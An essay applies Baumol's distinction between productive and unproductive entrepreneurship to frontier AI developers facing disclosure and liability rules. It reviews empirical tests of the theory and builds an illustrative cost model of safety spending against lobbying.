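# Baumol's productive and unproductive entrepreneurship applied to AI developers: do disclosure and liability rules lead to safety work or to rent-seeking?

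## Baumol's claim and what it would mean for an AI developer

The American economist William Baumol distinguished productive from unproductive entrepreneurship in *Entrepreneurship* (1990), an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Both apply the same talent to private gain. Productive entrepreneurship also adds to what society has, such as a new machine or a cheaper way of making cloth. Unproductive entrepreneurship transfers wealth or protects a position without adding anything, as when a merchant obtains a monopoly from the king. Economists call it destructive when it leaves society worse off. Baumol claims that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in where their laws and customs direct those people's effort.

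Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Legislators have begun to write disclosure and liability rules for them. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report facts, such as its plan for testing dangerous models or its account of an accident. Liability rules require it to pay for harm after it happens. Supporters hope that labs will respond by making their models safer. A lab could also respond by hiring lobbyists, or by writing documents that satisfy the wording of the law and change nothing else. Baumol's argument offers a way to think about which response to expect. But he wrote nothing about AI or safety, so applying his examples of monks and monopolists to labs requires inference at every step, and some of those inferences are weak.

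### The argument of 1990

Baumol started from Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who in 1912 described entrepreneurs as people who carry out "new combinations". Schumpeter listed five: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry, including building a monopoly or breaking one up. Economists had not asked what determines how entrepreneurs divide themselves among the five. Baumol thought this was because, monopoly aside, it makes little obvious difference to the public whether effort goes into better products or better processes, so the answer would have taught them little.

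Baumol added innovations in rent-seeking to the list. Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep gains that come from law or privilege rather than from serving customers better. His example is the discovery of a previously unused legal manoeuvre that diverts money to whoever exploits it first. The addition follows from his definition of entrepreneurs as people who are "ingenious and creative" in adding to "their own wealth, power, and prestige", which doesn't require the activity to be useful to anyone else.

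He then made three claims. The first is that the rules of the game, his phrase for the laws, customs and sources of prestige that set the relative payoffs of different activities, vary dramatically between times and places. The second is that what entrepreneurs do varies with these rules. The third is that how entrepreneurs divide their effort among activities can matter a great deal, along with other factors, for how much an economy innovates and how widely its inventions spread. In his account, the same individuals need not switch activities. When the rules change, people suited to the old activity may stop being entrepreneurs, and others suited to the new one may become entrepreneurs for the first time.

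Rome is Baumol's example of rules that discouraged productive entrepreneurship. A Roman of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero came home from an honest term as governor of Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces, over three times the yearly income he elsewhere gave as enough for a life of luxury. Trade and industry fell largely to freed slaves, who carried a social stigma for life. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but it did not come into general use until the fifth and sixth centuries AD. Engineers in Alexandria had a working steam engine and used it to open and close the doors of a temple.

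A thousand years later, water mills crowded the rivers of France and southern England. They sawed lumber, pounded cloth, and worked furnace bellows, and by the early fourteenth century Paris had 68 of them on less than a mile of the Seine. Baumol attributes their spread partly to better rewards, since towns had won protection from arbitrary confiscation, and the Cistercian monks, who built and improved mills on a large scale, had exemptions from tolls and tithes.

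Owners also went to court over their mills. In the twelfth century one owner of a water mill won a ban on nearby mills driven by animals or by hand, and the Cistercians had a reputation for the same tactic. The operators of two dams on one river sued each other from the later thirteenth century until the early fifteenth, when the upstream operator ran out of money for court fees. Baumol suggests that the monopoly may have attracted owners to the technology more than any gain in efficiency did. The same monastery could therefore both innovate and seek rents, which makes it harder to treat the two as alternatives.

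Baumol presented these examples as illustrations. He relied on secondary sources, noted that historians dispute many of the episodes, and wrote that the examples "hardly 'prove'" his second proposition. Later economists have tried to test the claim with data, with mixed success.

### Why he would change the rules and leave people alone

Although Baumol called it ridiculous to think that a Roman senator, a Chinese mandarin and an American industrialist wanted exactly the same things, he treated their goals as fixed for a practical reason. Policymakers cannot wait centuries for people's goals to change and are notoriously bad at changing them, but a legislature can quickly change what an activity pays.

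One of Baumol's examples is the 1624 Statute of Monopolies, which restricted the English Crown's power to grant monopolies. This may have pushed some reluctant entrepreneurs towards farming improvements and industry. Even if no one switched, more rent-seekers would have failed, which could have had much the same result. Baumol also favoured requiring companies that bring private antitrust suits to pay both sides' legal costs if they lose, so that fewer would use such suits to hinder competitors. He also compared antitrust rules in Japan and the United States. A Japanese firm needed the Fair Trade Commission's permission to sue another firm on antitrust grounds. The commission rarely gave permission, and the firm could not appeal a refusal. An American firm that won its suit could collect triple damages. Baumol pointed to these rules in discussing Japan's low rate of commercial litigation,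 which commentators often attribute to national character.

All of these measures lower the return on the unproductive route. Disclosure and liability rules for AI instead raise the cost of neglecting safety. This leaves the return on lobbying unchanged or increases it, because a company now has a costly rule to get rid of. A legislature that took Baumol seriously would therefore ask how much a safety rule rewards safety work and how much a company could gain by weakening the rule.

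Liability rules for AI could also encourage rent-seeking. Baumol named litigation as one of the leading forms of rent-seeking in his day, along with takeovers and tax avoidance. He wrote that executives spend much of their time on suits and countersuits, and that when a court can award billions, it becomes tempting to choose one's closest advisers from among lawyers rather than engineers. Under an AI liability rule, rivals might sue each other, and a lab might assign its best people to defending against claims instead of preventing them. The whole industry might campaign for a liability shield, a legal provision that frees a company from paying for some harms, usually on stated conditions. Companies facing many state rules could also seek pre-emption, where a federal law or policy displaces state laws on the same matter.

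The parallel is limited because Baumol was mostly thinking of firms that sue competitors, not people injured by a product. When injured people sue, they seek compensation, but they also enforce the liability rule. Making every losing plaintiff pay the lab's legal fees would reduce nuisance suits, but it would also deter people with good cases. Baumol saw this difficulty in antitrust, where he thought it would not be easy to discourage bad suits without undermining good ones.

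### What a lab can do with its talent and money

Four uses of a lab's effort matter for the argument:

- Capability work, which means training stronger models and finding better ways to train them.
- Safety work, which is effort that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Testing for dangerous abilities belongs here, as does research on keeping models under human control.
- Paper compliance, which is effort that meets the wording of a rule without lowering the risk of harm.
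- Influence effort, which is lobbying, campaign spending, litigation and advocacy meant to change a rule or its enforcement.

Capability work looks like Schumpeter's new goods and new methods. Paper compliance is plainly unproductive. Influence effort is harder to classify because it may or may not be rent-seeking. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call industry participation both an important part of policymaking and a possible cause of regulatory capture. Lab engineers know things about their models that legislators do not. A company that persuades a legislator to drop a clause that would cost money and prevent no accidents has done the public no harm.

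Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it regulates, or one firm in that industry, at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". The article lists conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. AI has all of them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the companies' hold over regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. Even where these conditions hold, showing that capture has happened in a given case requires knowing what a company asked for, what it got, and whether the public lost by it.

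The four uses also draw on different resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so a chip used for one is unavailable to the others. Lobbying needs hardly any chips, so a lab could double its lobbying without taking any away from safety research. It does need money, which the largest labs have, and some of the attention of senior people, which is scarcer. Baumol's picture of a fixed stock of talent moving between innovation and rent-seeking therefore fits a lab's executives better than its budget.

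### Counting harm that does not happen

Baumol judged entrepreneurship by output, innovation and productivity growth. In a footnote he said he was assuming a society that already wants productivity growth, and that he saw no basis for an economist to tell it to want something else. Much safety work scores badly by Baumol's standard. A team that spends three months testing a model and then recommends holding it back has delayed a new product without producing one.

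We can call that team productive only if we count the harm it prevented. Baumol leaves a little room for this, since at one point he compares activities by their contribution to "production or welfare", and preventing a disaster surely contributes to welfare. But prevented harm is hard to measure, because nobody observes an accident that didn't happen, and the people best placed to estimate how likely it was work for the company that wants the credit.

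Gan's model suggests what proper accounts would require. It measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard, not by the number of publications or tests. In the main scenario, a lab running at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. Gan presents these results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The 75 percent and the rate at which safety research reduces the hazard are both inputs to the model, and no lab has measured their real equivalents.

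Some safety work avoids this problem because customers will pay for it. A model that does not leak a client's files is a better product, and Baumol would easily have classified the work behind it as productive. The harder cases are those where the harm falls on people who are not customers.

In *Entrepreneurship*, which adds the question "Relative to what?" to Baumol's title, Lucas and Fuller (2017) argue that the social value of an entrepreneur's activity also depends on that person's next best alternative. By this reasoning, paper compliance at a lab can be worse than it looks. If a safety report takes a week that an engineer would otherwise have spent fixing a misuse filter, the rule requiring the report has made the model slightly more dangerous. If the engineer would otherwise have been helping the lobbyists with a technical briefing, the loss is smaller and may be nothing.

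### The rival inside the lab

Baumol set innovation against rent-seeking. In a lab the main competitor of safety work may be innovation itself.

The available figures tend to support this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research computing during one week in July. The estimate is rough because, as Gan notes, it relies on best-effort labels. Gan also calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, with the rest going to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic has told investors that demand for computing has historically exceeded what it had available. Gan infers that the company keeps chips in research that it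 could profitably use for customers, partly to stay ahead of its rivals. If so, safety researchers are competing for computing with work that the lab values more than immediate revenue.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. During the review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The finding shows that his stated wish to go slower had changed the pace little by then, but it does not show that managers moved people or chips away from safety, because METR believes that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with its own development.

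*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) traces the problem to fierce competition, which sets short-term pressure against long-term safety. A common worry about using liability to correct this is that a company too poor to pay for the damage it causes has little to fear from a lawsuit. The article finds little sign of this among the major AI developers. It treats proving causation as a bigger obstacle, especially where harm arises from many AI systems interacting. In such cases, in its view, courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable under present law.

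All this makes Baumol's categories hard to apply. Capability work adds to output, so it is productive in his terms. If it also raises the chance of a catastrophe, it might be destructive overall, in the sense of the working paper *A Model of Destructive Entrepreneurship*, which defines the term as wealth-destroying. Naudé has extended Baumol's typology to digital business and includes cybercrime and "awful AI" among the harms. But nobody can say beforehand whether a particular model will turn out to be productive or destructive.

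Closing off rent-seeking therefore need not produce safety work. If a legislature banned all lobbying by AI companies, the companies would most likely spend the money saved on chips for training. Only a rule that increases the reward for safety work relative to capability work would do much to change that, and recent commitments mostly don't affect this relative reward. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised monitoring, internal controls and independent auditors, but as Gan points out, the accord doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research.

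A disclosure rule could at least make the split visible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with details of its purpose, assess how much each one serves capability research, and publish the totals. They judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, and they put the error at about 6 percent even with much heavier auditing. Gan adds that genuine safety research can also advance capability. A lab under pressure to report a large safety share would therefore be tempted to relabel existing work as safety research, which takes little effort and achieves compliance only on paper.

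### Do labs want what Baumol's entrepreneurs want?

Holding goals fixed is harder to defend when a company has written unusual goals into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board.

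If those arrangements govern decisions, Anthropic might do safety work that no rule rewards, and Baumol's theory would explain less of what it does. But a duty to balance interests leaves open how much weight each should get. Baumol's entrepreneurs also pursue prestige as well as wealth, so a reputation for caution is a private gain, and perhaps helps to recruit researchers who worry about the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and Baumol would have concentrated on requiring them to.

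### Evidence for and against

Baumol insisted that his hypotheses were testable and "no tissue of tautologies", but they could easily become tautological when applied to AI. If researchers conclude that a new law rewarded safety work because safety work increased after it passed, or lobbying because lobbying increased, then no outcome could count against the theory. They have to work out the payoffs before looking at what the labs did. Those payoffs depend on what compliance costs, what a company would save by weakening the rule, who checks for violations, and what happens to a company that gets caught.

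The application of Baumol's claim to AI developers gains support if labs shift their effort toward the activities that a rule change makes more rewarding, and if companies the rule doesn't cover do not shift at the same time. Companies should respond with paperwork to a rule that a document can satisfy, and should make more changes to their models under a rule with outside inspection and real penalties. They will probably also lobby more under the second kind of rule if the penalties are large and legislators can still be persuaded.

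Baumol's claim loses support if labs under very different rules behave alike, since that would suggest that competition or the founders' convictions matter more. It also loses support if safety work and influence effort rise together as companies grow. The Cistercians both built better mills and sued their neighbours, and a rich lab may likewise do more of both. A lab that campaigns for a rule that costs it money would also be hard for the claim to explain, though one would first have to check whether the rule costs smaller rivals more.

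Spending on lobbying will be easier to measure than spending on safety. American law requires companies to disclose publicly what they spend on federal lobbying, while any figure outsiders may get for a lab's safety spending depends on what the lab itself labels as safety.

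## How well Baumol's claim has stood up to tests

Baumol claimed that the rules of the game affect what enterprising people do, which in turn affects how fast an economy grows. Economists have found evidence for both links among students, American states and Italian firms. They have had more trouble showing that the rules cause the differences in what people do, since a country's laws and its people's careers may both result from something else, such as its wealth or history.

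### Engineers and lawyers

In 1991, a year after Baumol's article, economists tested the second link by treating engineering students as future innovators and law students as future rent-seekers. They compared each group's share of students with economic growth per head in 91 countries between 1970 and 1985. Countries where engineering's share was ten percentage points higher grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. Countries where law's share was ten points higher grew about 0.3 points slower, but this difference could have been due to chance. In the full sample, the advantage of engineering disappeared when the economists accounted for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval. Perhaps countries that invest heavily also train many engineers.

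Alexeev, Natkhov and Polishchuk (2017), in *Institutions and the Allocation of Talent*, used similar data to test the first link. Across about 100 countries, the share of graduates who studied law was almost twice as high where the rule of law was below the median, while the share who studied science was more than 40 percent higher where it was above the median. No other field showed a significant link with the quality of institutions. To help separate cause from correlation, they also looked for historical factors that might have shaped a country's institutions without directly influencing today's students, such as the death rates of early European settlers. They concede that these death rates only weakly predict most of their measures, and using them cut the sample to 35 countries.

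Alexeev and colleagues have better evidence from Russia, because its regions share one legal system and one national university entrance exam. Their data cover about 1.3 million students who enrolled between 2011 and 2014. In regions with a better investment climate, more high-scoring students chose science and engineering, and fewer chose law and public administration. Among all students, the differences were in the same direction but mostly not statistically significant. If the most able people respond most to the rules, as Alexeev and colleagues argue, that would matter for frontier AI developers, which recruit from that group.

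Law degrees are a crude measure of rent-seeking, though. Where courts are weak, people need lawyers to protect what they own, so some of the extra law students may be preparing to defend producers. A student's choice of degree is also quite unlike a company's choice, because the student has to pick one career while the company can hire both engineers and lawyers.

### American states

Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, tested the claim on the 48 contiguous US states around 2000. He measured the rules with an index of economic freedom, which gives higher scores to states with small governments, low taxes and lightly regulated labour markets. He measured productive activity by venture capital, patents, growth in self-employment and the opening of new business premises. His measures of unproductive activity were the number of political and lobbying organisations in each state capital per million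 residents and a survey in which lawyers rated the fairness of state courts.

A state that scored one point higher on the ten-point index, roughly the gap between 35th and 15th place, had 39 percent more venture capital per resident and 37 percent more patents. It also had 56 to 67 percent fewer lobbying organisations, depending on how broadly Sobel defined them. These figures adjust for age, education, sex ratio and population density. He got similar results with index scores from several years earlier, which makes it less likely that a thriving business sector had produced the good scores. But using earlier scores doesn't rule out lasting differences between states as the cause. For instance, voters who like small government may also like starting companies.

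Sobel's lobbying results are the less reliable half of his findings. When he compared the states' rankings instead of the raw figures, the link between economic freedom and lobbying organisations disappeared. A weak link reappeared only after he dropped five states. His measure may also exaggerate lobbying in small states, since every state capital attracts some organisations, however small the population. North Dakota and Montana come near the bottom of his overall ranking, although Delaware, also small, comes first. Washington and North Dakota have the same economic freedom score, yet Washington ranks second and North Dakota last.

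Sobel's test also has an opinion about liability built into it, which is a bigger problem for applying it to AI. He counted lawsuits as unproductive, using ratings that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had helped to produce. His recommended reforms include limits on liability and caps on medical malpractice damages. By these standards, a law that made labs pay for the harm their models cause would count as a worse institution whether or not it made the models safer. Sobel's results are therefore relevant to Baumol's general claim, but they can't help us choose between holding labs liable and shielding them from liability.

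### Italian firms and their politicians

The evidence closest to the AI question comes from companies that can both innovate and build political connections. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), in *Connecting to Power*, combined Italian social security records, company accounts, patents and election results from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as politically connected in any year when it employed a serving local politician. Italian councillors often keep ordinary jobs, and local governments issue many of the permits and licences that firms need. In the average industry, about 4.5 percent of firms were connected, but they accounted for a third of employment. Among firms with more than 100 workers, 45 percent were connected.

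Akcigit and colleagues then ranked the 20 largest firms in each regional market by their share of its employment. The closer a firm was to the top, the more politicians it employed per 100 white-collar staff. Among firms that patented, those nearer the top had fewer patents per 100 white-collar staff. They call this combination the leadership paradox. The patent result held when they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so the leaders were not making up for fewer patents with better ones.

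This pattern would appear if firms switched from innovating to defending their position as they gained market share, but it could have other explanations. Older firms also patent less and employ more politicians, and large American firms innovate less for their size too. A market leader might have run out of easy inventions and become an attractive employer for councillors at the same time.

Akcigit and colleagues studied the effects of political connections using elections won by narrow margins. They compared firms that employed a politician from the winning party with firms that employed one from the losing party. Because the elections were so close, luck largely decided which firms gained a connection to the party in power. The two groups had also been growing at similar rates before the election. Over the following year, employment grew about four percentage points more at firms on the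 winning side. There was no detectable difference in the growth of output per worker, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a difference of several points in either direction.

This is the best causal evidence in any of these studies, and it shows that a connection to the winning side helps a firm expand, which gives firms a reason to want one. It does not show that connections make firms innovate less, because the finding about patents comes from the comparison by market rank, not from the close elections.

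Connections were most common in industries with a lot of bureaucracy, which Akcigit and colleagues measured by how often newspaper articles about an industry used words such as "licence" and "red tape". An industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had a 44 percent larger share of connected firms. Industries that sold more to the government showed no such pattern, so firms seem to have sought connections more for help with rules than for public contracts. Markets with more connected firms also had fewer new entrants, and those that did enter were more likely to be connected themselves. In the published *Econometrica* version, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) conclude that the gains from connections do not make up for the growth lost when new firms stay out.

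If AI developers behave like Italian firms, each new safety rule will make political connections more valuable, and the largest labs will be best placed to acquire them. The comparison is limited because a town councillor can speed up a permit but cannot rewrite national law, and because the leading AI companies are still producing new models quickly, unlike a regional market leader with few patents.

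### When entrepreneurs write the rules

Sobel's regressions treat a state's rules as something entrepreneurs respond to. Douhan and Henrekson (2008), in *Entrepreneurship and Second-best Institutions*, object that the theory is circular because entrepreneurs also change the rules that are supposed to determine where their talent goes. They call changing the rules institutional entrepreneurship, as opposed to business entrepreneurship, which changes what firms produce and how.

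They also distinguish the written rule from the rule in practice. A successful lobbyist changes the text of a law, while a tax consultant who finds a loophole changes only how the law affects clients. Paper compliance by a lab would be like using a loophole. If a company can satisfy a disclosure law with a vague document, and the regulator accepts it, the law is weaker in practice than the one the legislature passed.

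*Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023), a review of the theory and its later extensions, describes a 1995 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which rent-seeking reinforces itself. As more people seek rents, they take more from producers, so producing pays less and more people give it up. Two societies that start with slightly different rules can end up with very different amounts of rent-seeking, and a small reform may not be enough to move a society out of a state of high rent-seeking. If this is right, a correlation like Sobel's could arise partly because lobbyists had made the rules worse.

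One defense of Baumol is that most rules change slowly. Minniti and colleagues borrow a scheme from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which customs take centuries to change, constitutions and property law take decades or more, and the way governments enforce contracts takes one to ten years. Baumol took all of these as given and asked what people do within them. That assumption is close enough to true for a Roman merchant or a small manufacturer in Ohio, because neither could expect to change the law in time to profit from it.

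Changing the rules can also benefit everyone. Minniti and colleagues give the example of Chinese entrepreneurs who lobbied officials, and sometimes broke the law, to do business that the state had banned or tightly controlled. The entrepreneurs persuaded the authorities to adopt market reforms in farming and finance that also benefited other people. The circularity makes it harder to predict what entrepreneurs will do, but it is no reason to assume their influence is harmful.

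### Who decides what counts as productive

Douhan and Henrekson also argue that nobody can label an activity productive or unproductive without knowing the rules around it. Their example is a business owner who finds an ingenious way through the bureaucracy to get a production licence. This effort would be wasted in a country with sensible rules, but nothing gets produced without it where the owner lives. They also discuss research suggesting that the Sicilian Mafia arose partly because the state failed to protect property after a land reform, and the Mafia sold protection instead.

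Douhan and Henrekson list the American class actions against the tobacco and asbestos industries among their examples of people who profit by threatening to use a costly rule against a firm. They add that such a rule may still be good for society. A lawsuit against an AI lab may likewise serve the public or only the people who bring it, and the lawyers might do the same work in both cases.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an activity with. The licence-seeker's work looks wasteful compared with what would happen in an ideal country, but useful given the country as it is. Stating the comparison therefore settles many cases, but not those where people disagree about the facts, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the danger is small will regard a testing requirement as red tape and a campaign against it as a public service.

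A further doubt is that some of Baumol's historical examples look more like officials than entrepreneurs. Cicero made his money as a provincial governor, and the Chinese examples are mostly scholars who rose through the imperial examinations into government posts. Baumol could answer that his definition of an entrepreneur is broad enough to include them, but a broad definition also makes it easier to find examples that fit. Douhan and Henrekson leave out people with formal power over the rules, which would exclude a governor. Excluding officials would remove some of Baumol's best stories, but it would leave the English mill owners and would not affect the Italian results, which concern private companies.

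### More of one without less of the other

Baumol's argument depends on enterprising talent being scarce, so that a person who takes up rent-seeking is lost to innovation. Sobel built this into his model by assuming that the productive and unproductive shares of effort add up to one, and he concluded that there is clearly a trade-off between them. The scores he published for each state give little support for that. The correlation between productive and unproductive activity is only about −0.2, which could easily be chance in a sample of 48. Colorado, for example, has the highest productive score and the twelfth-highest unproductive one, while South Dakota is near the bottom on both.

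Total effort can grow because a rich place or company can pay for more of everything. In Italy, the political effort seems to have used up little talent, because in 63 percent of cases a firm's first political connection came through someone who already worked there. If connections hold back innovation in Italy, they may do so mainly by keeping rivals out rather than by taking engineers away from their work.

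Senior people still have limited time to divide among activities, but a rise in a company's political spending is poor evidence that the company is doing less of anything else.

### A few large firms and unfinished laws

The objection that entrepreneurs write the rules is most serious when Baumol's claim is applied to AI. No single firm in Sobel's data could expect to change its state's economic freedom score, but a frontier developer can reasonably hope to change a bill that will bind only a few companies, especially before the legislature has voted on it. A prediction that ignores this influence will overestimate how much safety work a proposed rule produces. Douhan and Henrekson hypothesize that institutional entrepreneurs have the most room to act when rules are complicated and inconsistent. AI law would be a natural place to test this, because state, federal and European rules overlap.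 If rent-seeking reinforces itself, as in Acemoglu's model, early victories may matter most, since a lab that wins an exemption will have more money for its next campaign.

Disagreement over what counts as productive is almost as serious a problem, because a lab that asks for a change in a bill can nearly always describe the change as an improvement, and may believe it. Total effort may also grow, so a lab could lobby more without doing less safety work. This makes it hard to infer neglect of safety from lobbying figures, particularly while the labs' revenues are rising fast. It matters less when comparing how a lab divides its senior people's time, if the lab will reveal it. The complaint about Roman governors hardly matters here, because the labs are businesses by any definition.

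There are also too few labs to use the methods behind the better studies. Akcigit and colleagues had data on thousands of close elections and about a million firms with published accounts. With only a few frontier developers, one founder's convictions or one lawsuit can outweigh any general tendency. The main evidence is therefore the order of events: what a company was doing before a rule appeared, what it asked legislators to change, and what it did once the text was final.

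## A worked model of a lab choosing between safety and influence

A lab's response to a new rule depends on what each possible response would save it. A small model helps to work this out before looking at any lab's behaviour. The one below uses made-up numbers and applies Baumol's idea to a single company, but neither he nor any other author cited here proposed it.

### Two ways to cut a liability bill

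Suppose a law makes a lab pay for the harm its models cause. If the lab does nothing about it, it expects to pay K, the probability of harm multiplied by the damages. It can spend s on safety work, which lowers the expected harm. It can also spend r on influence effort, which lowers the share of the harm it has to pay for. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the lab minimises its total cost:

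s + r + K/((1 + as)(1 + br))

Here a is how fast safety spending lowers the risk, and b is how fast spending on influence lowers the share of the harm the lab pays for. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.08, the lab must spend $20 million on safety work to halve the expected harm, but only $12.5 million on influence to halve its share.

At the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on either activity saves exactly one dollar of expected liability. For safety the saving is Ka/((1 + as)²(1 + br)), and for influence it is Kb/((1 + as)(1 + br)²). Setting both equal to one and solving gives:

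s + 1/a = r + 1/b = (K/(ab))^(1/3)

With K = 100, the right-hand side is about 29.2, so the lab spends $9.2 million on safety and $16.7 million on influence. If courts start awarding twice as much for the same harm, K rises to 200 and the lab spends $16.8 million on safety and $24.3 million on influence. Tougher liability raises both kinds of spending, so a jump in lobbying after a law passes doesn't show that the law has failed.

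| Case | Safety | Influence | Harm left, as % of harm with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 100 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 68 |
| Liability doubled (K = 200) | 16.8 | 24.3 | 54 |
| K = 100, influence half as effective (b = 0.04) | 16.8 | 11.8 | 54 |
| K = 100, influence impossible | 24.7 | 0 | 45 |

Making the rule half as easy to bend improves safety exactly as much as doubling the liability, and it reduces lobbying, which doubling the liability would increase. Influence crowds out safety even though the lab in this model has no fixed budget. After spending $16.7 million on influence, the lab expects to pay for only 43 percent of any harm, so preventing a dollar of harm saves it only 43 cents.

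Weak liability produces the worst result. With these values of a and b, the lab does nothing if K is below 12.5. If K is between 12.5 and 32, it spends money on influence and none on safety. It starts to make its models safer only when K is above 32.

The model treats all influence as rent-seeking because influence in the model only shifts the cost of harm to someone else. It therefore doesn't cover a lab that persuades a legislature to drop a useless clause. It also treats b as fixed, but in practice b is probably high while a bill is in committee and much lower once a law has survived a few elections and court challenges.

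### When one activity takes all the money

The lab divides its money because each activity becomes less effective the more it spends on it. A different formula removes that feature:

s + r + K·exp(−as − br)

Now every $13.9 million spent on safety halves the remaining liability, as does every $8.7 million spent on influence. The lab therefore spends only on safety if a is larger than b, and only on influence if b is larger. With the same numbers as before, it spends $26.0 million on influence and nothing on safety. Doubling K raises influence spending to $34.7 million and leaves safety spending at zero. If b instead drops from 0.08 to 0.04, below a, the lab spends nothing on influence and $32.2 million on safety.

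The first formula seems more accurate for safety work, since a lab will usually make the cheap fixes first. Influence may fit neither formula. Half a campaign for an exemption might achieve nothing, and a lab that has won a complete exemption gains nothing by lobbying further. Still, under both formulas the split between safety and influence depends mainly on how easily the lab can weaken the rule compared with how easily it can lower the risk, while the size of the penalty has more effect on the total. A legislature that wants safety work should therefore worry at least as much about exemptions and enforcement as about the size of the damages.

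### Rewarding a published score

A disclosure rule works differently because it rewards what a lab publishes. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some are measurable. They use the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Teachers may respond by drilling the basic skills that the tests cover and neglecting curiosity and creative thinking. Some may cheat, like a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving students test answers.

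To add disclosure to the model, suppose the lab publishes a safety score that customers and officials reward. Each million dollars spent on writing (w) adds one point to the score, while each million spent on safety work (s) adds only 0.2 points. The reward is D·ln(1 + 0.2s + w), which grows more slowly as the score rises. Writing raises the score five times as much per dollar as safety work does, so the lab has a strong incentive to choose paper compliance.

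The rule still helps. The lab spends on writing until the last dollar spent earns one dollar of reward. At that point a dollar of safety work earns 20 cents, so it effectively costs the lab 80 cents. With K = 100, safety spending rises from $9.2 million to $13.9 million, and influence spending falls from $16.7 million to $14.6 million.

Raising the reward, D, from 10 to 20 increases the lab's spending on writing from $6.2 million to $16.2 million but leaves its safety spending unchanged. Checking the documents does more good. If D is 20 and auditors make writing half as effective at raising the score, safety spending rises to $21.1 million and spending on writing falls to $9.6 million.

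These results favor disclosure more than Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would, because this lab can always hire more writers. If the same engineers have to write the reports and fix the models, a bigger reward for the score can draw them away from fixing the models. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the reward for a measurable task should be weaker when a competing task is hard to measure, and that sometimes there should be no reward at all. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to observe. A builder trying to earn the bonus might neglect the quality of the work, which is harder for the owner to judge.

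The private regulators who check AI companies have incentives too. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model these regulators as choosing whether to pay for good detection tools or save the money. AI companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. Paying regulators only when they catch someone can discourage them from investing in detection, because companies behave well in front of a capable regulator, who then catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators, except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

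### Harm bigger than the company

So far the lab has been able to pay whatever a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when whoever causes the harm can't pay in full. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it regardless of fault. Once assets pass a certain level, care rises with them.

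This caps K for the lab. If a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and a lab that could pay in full would spend $43 million on safety. A lab worth $10 billion can lose only a tenth as much, so K is 100 and safety spending is back at $9.2 million, where it would stay even if legal damages doubled.

The lower figure assumes that influence raises the lab's chance of a complete exemption. Halving the damages wouldn't help this lab, because it couldn't pay $50 billion either. A lab that faces ruinous claims should therefore seek influence only if it could win a complete exemption. Otherwise, its best response is to spend more on safety.

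The ceiling hardly matters to the largest developers in ordinary accidents, but it does in catastrophes. The Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

Shavell considers several remedies, and none is clean:

- A negligence rule holds a company liable only if it took too little care. Careful companies escape liability altogether, which gives them a sharper incentive, and some will take proper care even though they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. For AI, this would also give labs a reason to lobby over what counts as proper care.
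- Compulsory insurance works if insurers can observe how careful a company is and price the policy accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company in Shavell's model takes no care at all, because it no longer has even its own assets at risk.
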